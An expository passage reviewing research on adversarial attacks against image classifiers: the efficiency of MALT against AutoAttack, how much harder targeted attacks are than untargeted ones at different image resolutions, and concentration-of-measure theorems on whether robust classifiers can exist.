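The gains are at most seven images out of 10,000 on CIFAR-100 and three out of 5,000 on ImageNet. The speed-up matters more. For an input that survives every attack, Melamed and colleagues count 1,900 forward and backward passes for MALT and 9,727 for AutoAttack. The speed-up is smaller on CIFAR-100 because AutoAttack finds more errors early and can skip its remaining attacks on those images.

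Most of this saving comes from leaving out Square Attack, which accounts for 5,000 of AutoAttack's passes, and FAB, which accounts for another 2,727. Melamed and colleagues found that neither was needed on their nine models. But MALT relies on gradients both to choose its target classes and to run its attacks, so an evaluator who suspects gradient masking should keep Square Attack.

The method also assumes that a boundary that looks close at the original input will still be close after the attack has changed the input. Melamed and colleagues found that, within the budget, the gradient changed very little in random directions and more in the direction of an attack. Checking all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the first 100 didn't improve the result on the model tested, so 100 seem to be enough for that model.

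Their derivation is for l2 changes, but the tests used l-infinity budgets, for which the nearest boundaries may belong to different labels.

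## How much harder a chosen label is to force

With three or more classes, forcing a chosen label usually takes a larger change to the input than causing any error. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how much larger, and tested whether the gap depends on the number of pixels.

They used three image datasets:

- VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed.
- Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes.
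- ResynthDB has 17,411 generated images, and the task is to identify which of 10 generators made each one.

They shrank every image to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. The subject of each image stays the same across these sizes, while the number of colour values grows from 12,288 to 480,000. At each resolution they trained three convolutional networks (MobileNet, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet) and a small classifier on top of CLIP, a pretrained image model. Each of these four architectures had a version with no defence, one with adversarial training, one that compresses its input as a JPEG and one that removes noise from its input. That makes 16 models per resolution and 192 in all.

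Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 16 models using PGD in l2, with a budget too large to constrain the search. Each attack stopped as soon as the model gave a wrong label or, in the targeted version, the chosen one. For each model, they report the mean squared change per colour value at which 90% of attacks had succeeded. They then compared targeted and untargeted attacks on the most robust model.

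The table divides the targeted figure by the untargeted one. The mean squared change grows with the square of the l2 length, so the square roots in brackets are the ratios of l2 length:

| Dataset | Target | 64 pixels | 128 pixels | 256 pixels | 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | Average | 3.82 (1.95) | 3.32 (1.82) | 2.17 (1.47) | 2.25 (1.50) |
| VegSeed | Hardest | 6.25 (2.50) | 4.50 (2.12) | 2.97 (1.72) | 3.15 (1.77) |
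| Food-30 | Average | 3.56 (1.89) | 3.17 (1.78) | 2.92 (1.71) | 2.63 (1.62) |
| Food-30 | Hardest | 5.46 (2.34) | 5.00 (2.24) | 4.15 (2.04) | 4.41 (2.10) |
| ResynthDB | Average | 3.46 (1.86) | 2.27 (1.51) | 2.52 (1.59) | 3.90 (1.97) |
| ResynthDB | Hardest | 6.46 (2.54) | 3.41 (1.85) | 3.71 (1.93) | 6.48 (2.55) |

Measured by l2 length, forcing a chosen label took a change 1.5 to 2 times as large, on average, as an untargeted attack did. For the hardest target, the change was at most about 2.5 times as large. On VegSeed and Food-30, the ratio was lower at 400 pixels than at 64. On ResynthDB, the ratio fell at first but was slightly above its starting value by 400 pixels.

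Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attribute the rise on ResynthDB to numerical fluctuations, because the changes there are extremely small. It may also have come from a change of model, since the most robust ResynthDB model was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256, and CLIP with JPEG compression at 400. The model also changed on VegSeed, from EfficientNet at 64 pixels to ResNet-50 at the other resolutions. Only Food-30 had the same architecture and defence at every resolution, so its fall from 3.56 to 2.63 is the cleanest evidence that the gap narrows.

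The table makes the size of the gap look more certain than it is. The untargeted attack's step size was tuned to keep its changes small, while the targeted attack's was fixed, which may have inflated the ratios. Neither attack is guaranteed to find the smallest change that works. Each ratio also compares two 90% thresholds, so it doesn't measure how much harder it is to force a chosen label on a typical image.

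### Smaller changes per pixel, longer changes overall

Resolution had a larger effect on the untargeted attack itself. From 64 to 400 pixels, the mean squared change needed for 90% success fell by a factor of about 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and more than 20 on ResynthDB. On Food-30, the attack needed a smaller change at every increase in resolution for all 16 combinations of architecture and defence.

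The total l2 length of the change went up, however. The next table converts the untargeted figures into both measures. The typical change is the root mean square, in steps of 1/255, the smallest difference that an ordinary image file can store:

| Dataset | Typical change per value, 64 pixels | Typical change per value, 400 pixels | l2 length, 64 pixels | l2 length, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
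| VegSeed | 6.6 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

An evaluator who used the same l2 budget at both resolutions would conclude that more pixels make these models more robust, while one who used the same budget per pixel would conclude the opposite. The change per pixel better indicates whether people can see an attack, but the ResynthDB changes at 400 pixels are so small that rounding would probably remove much of them when the image is saved.

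Adversarial training may have exaggerated the trend among the models that used it. The training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01. If that size is an l2 length, as is usual for l2 attacks, the attack could move an image by at most 2 at any resolution, which is a far smaller change per pixel at 400 pixels than at 64. This limit can't fully explain the trend, because models trained without attacks showed it too.

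### Why most points can be close to a boundary

One proposed explanation is concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. If a region contains at least half of such a space, almost every point outside the region is close to it.

A two-class model could label 64 by 64 pixel colour images "bright" if their average value is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise. If each of an image's 12,288 colour values is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, the average is almost always very near 0.5. Changing all the values slightly in the same direction therefore flips the label. An l2 change of 0.87 is enough for 99.7% of these images, while two random images are typically about 45 apart in l2 distance.

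A more complicated boundary wouldn't help much. Inputs with $n$ values between 0 and 1 form a cube. If a region fills at least half of the cube's volume, at least 99.4% of the cube is within an l2 distance of 1 of that region. This holds for any shape of region and any $n$. The cube's diagonal has length $\sqrt{n}$, so a distance of 1 becomes a smaller fraction of the diagonal as $n$ grows.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, turned this into a theorem about classifiers. Take a class whose region, the set of inputs that the model assigns to it, fills at most half of the cube. Let $U$ be the highest value of the class's probability density, which is 1 if the class is spread evenly over the whole cube and larger if it is bunched together. For a random input from this class, the probability that the model misclassifies it or that an l2 change of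 at most $\epsilon$ can cause an error is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}.$$

(The theorem as first printed has $2\pi$ in the exponent, a slip that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues corrected from the proof.)

In the proof, the points outside the class's region fill at least half of the cube, so almost every point in the cube is within $\epsilon$ of one of them. The safe inputs are those more than $\epsilon$ from every point outside the region, and they occupy a tiny volume. The probability that an input from the class is safe is at most that volume times $U$.

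For $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the theorem guarantees that at least 99.3% of inputs are misclassified or open to attack. On a 400-by-400-pixel colour image, a perturbation of l2 length 1 typically changes each value by only 0.0014. The same formula gives a much weaker guarantee for l-infinity attacks. At a budget of 8/255, its value is below zero even for $U = 1$, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some regions come close to this limit, so a better proof couldn't improve it much.

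### What the theorem covers with two classes

With three or more classes, at most one region can fill more than half of the cube, so the theorem covers all the other classes. With two classes, it covers both only if each region fills exactly half. Otherwise it covers only the class whose region contains the smaller share of all possible inputs, which may not be the less common class in the data.

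Suppose a model assigns 90% of the cube to class A and 10% to class B. The theorem covers inputs from B. An input from A can become an error only by reaching B's region, which is too small for the theorem. But Shafahi and colleagues' underlying lemma works for regions of any size, and it shows that A's inputs need only a little more room. If a region fills a share $V$ of the cube, with $V$ below one half, the extra l2 distance is at most

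$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(V)}{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, as in randomised smoothing. For a share of 10%, this is 0.51. The extra distance grows without limit as B's region shrinks to nothing, which fits the case of a model that always answers A and can't be attacked at all.

### The theorem for a chosen label

Reaching B's region from A is already a targeted attack, and the same reasoning extends to any number of classes. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove a version of this result for a chosen target class. They assume that every class's region fills at least a fraction $V_0$ of the cube, and that neither $V_0$ nor the density limit $U$ depends on the number of dimensions.

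The proof widens the target's region in two stages. Widening it by a distance $\epsilon_0$ makes it fill at least half of the cube, where

$$\epsilon_0 = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi}}.$$

To see why, suppose the widened region still filled less than half of the cube. The remainder would then fill more than half, so nearly every point in the cube would be within $\epsilon_0$ of it. No point of the target region is that close, so the few exceptions would have to include the whole target region, which is too large for that. The widened region must therefore fill at least half of the cube. Widening it by a further $\epsilon$ then covers all but a fraction $e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}$ of the cube, as in the untargeted case.

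Choosing the label therefore adds a distance $\epsilon_0$ that doesn't depend on the number of pixels $n$. This distance is 0.93 with 15 equal regions and 1.48 with 1,000, so even a large increase in the number of classes adds little. For a fixed mean squared change $\gamma$, the basic distance $\epsilon = \sqrt{n\gamma}$ grows with $n$, so the ratio of targeted to untargeted distortion tends to 1.

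For finite images, the theorem allows the mean squared change to grow by a factor of

$$\left(1 + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/V_0)}{\pi n \gamma}}\right)^2.$$

For example, with $V_0 = 1/15$ and the untargeted changes measured on VegSeed, the factor is about 2.7 at 64 pixels and 2.0 at 400. The preceding step of the proof has no 2 in front of the square root, and without that 2 the factors fall to about 1.75 and 1.45.

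The measured average ratios were 3.82 and 2.25. They fall with resolution as the formula does, but they are higher. The comparison is loose, partly because $\gamma$ in the theorem is a change large enough to guarantee errors, whereas the measured value is what one attack needed. With 15 classes, a minimum share of 1/15 also requires every region to be exactly the same size, and nobody has measured the regions of these networks. Almost all of the cube consists of images that look like random noise, and if a network assigns nearly all of them to one class, the other 14 regions may be tiny. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider a minimum share reasonable for an accurate classifier, but accuracy on photographs is weak evidence of how a network divides up noise.

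### Real images fill very little of the cube

The density limit $U$ is a more serious problem. Both theorems are useful only if a class is spread thinly over the cube, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are packed into extremely small parts of it.

They drew a box around the images of each class, with sides along the directions in which the images vary, and expressed its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. On VegSeed the average $\lambda$ was 0.80 for images of 32 pixels per side, 1.82 for 64 and 2.91 for 96. The average also rose on the other two datasets, so the volume shrinks faster than exponentially as the resolution increases.

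A class inside such a box has a $U$ of at least $e^{\lambda n}$, so the untargeted theorem guarantees nothing unless $\pi\gamma$ is greater than $\lambda$. On VegSeed at 64 pixels, meeting this condition would take a mean squared change of about 0.58, whereas turning any image into uniform mid-grey takes at most 0.25. The attacks needed 0.00067, almost 900 times less than the theorem would require.

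The volumes are rough estimates. The method needs more images than each image has colour values, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 30,000 images per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. A 96-by-96-pixel image has 27,648 colour values, only slightly fewer than the number of images, so some sides of the box are probably too short, which would exaggerate the trend. Still, the estimates would have to be enormously wrong for the theorems to apply at realistic budgets.

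### Robust classifiers may be possible

Tightly packed classes help a defender. In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call such a class localised.

Robust inputs must lie deeper than the attack budget inside their class's region, and in high dimensions very little of a region's volume is that deep. If the region were a ball of radius 1 in 12,288 dimensions, the part more than 0.01 from its surface would hold about $2 \times 10^{-54}$ of the volume. For the class to be robust against changes of 0.01, nearly all its inputs must lie in that core.

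Two localised classes might occupy the same small set, so Pal and colleagues also require that few inputs of any class lie within twice the attack budget of the sets where the other classes concentrate. If both conditions hold, a robust classifier exists. It gives each class's label to everything within one budget of that class's set, with some adjustment where these areas overlap.

Their main example has two classes on the surface of a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1. Class 1 occupies a small cap, the region within a distance of 0.1 of a point $P$, and is densest near $P$. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. Shafahi and colleagues' version of the theorem for spheres applies to class 1, which has the smaller region, but it gives no guarantee because the density at $P$ is infinite. A flat boundary around the cap is robust. Points in class 1 are equally likely to be at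 any distance from $P$ up to 0.1, so an attack with a budget of 0.01 can push only the outermost 10% of them across the boundary. Almost none of class 2 is close enough to be pushed across in the other direction.

This is consistent with the earlier theorem, which still holds for classes that are spread out. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) makes the same argument for attacks that change only a limited number of features.

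Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether real images meet the second condition. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) likewise notes that Pal's theorem gives no way to find the sets or test whether they are far enough apart. Even if we knew that a robust classifier exists, we would still have to train one, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) suggests that training may be the hard part.

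For two classes, *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds how far a robust classifier can be from the Bayes classifier, the most accurate one possible without attacks. If the model is flexible enough, the distance between their decision regions is at most proportional to the attack budget $\epsilon$, or to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ when the Bayes classifier is less regular. The accuracy a defender loses on unattacked inputs also depends on how many inputs lie between the two decision boundaries.

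### Is it the space, the images or the network?

If the geometric theorems don't apply to real images, something else must explain why attacks need smaller changes per pixel at higher resolution. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the number of dimensions alone isn't responsible. They enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a square block of copies, and proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness per pixel unchanged. Networks with ordinary training became easier to fool on the enlarged digits, but adversarially trained networks kept about the same robustness per pixel, consistent with the proof. They also compared MNIST at 56 pixels per side with CIFAR-10, which has about as many input values per image. The CIFAR-10 model was far easier to fool, which they attribute to its more varied images.

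Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, attribute adversarial vulnerability to the networks themselves. Networks with $d$ inputs usually start with weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, which keeps the strength of their internal signals steady. Small changes add up as they do in a linear model, so an attack that shifts every input by $\epsilon$ moves the output by about $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. They prove this growth for many architectures before training, and they also observed it in trained networks on CIFAR-10 images enlarged by copying pixels. Strong enough adversarial training removed the growth, but accuracy began to fall at about the same training strength.

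Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also shrank detailed photographs from 12 classes and found that adversarial training balanced accuracy and robustness better on the full-size versions. This seems to conflict with the 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, but that study compared the change needed to fool each model without holding accuracy fixed, and its high-resolution models were usually more accurate. A high-resolution model could be easier to fool under one training recipe and still offer the better balance under another.

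Network size alone does not easily explain the results for the CLIP models. They resize every image to 224 pixels per side, so the network's input has the same number of values at all four resolutions. On Food-30, the mean squared change needed to fool the undefended CLIP model still fell by a factor of 6.5 as the resolution rose from 64 to 400 pixels. At higher resolutions, the attacker could control more values and the image contained more detail.

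Steeper gradients also wouldn't explain why the gap between targeted and untargeted attacks narrows. In a linear model, if the weights behind every margin double while the margins stay the same, the smallest change needed to reach each target halves, so the ratio between targeted and untargeted changes stays the same. A falling ratio means the boundaries have moved relative to one another. The targeted theorem predicts such a fall, but only for data unlike real images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open how much of the effect comes from geometry, the data or the networks.
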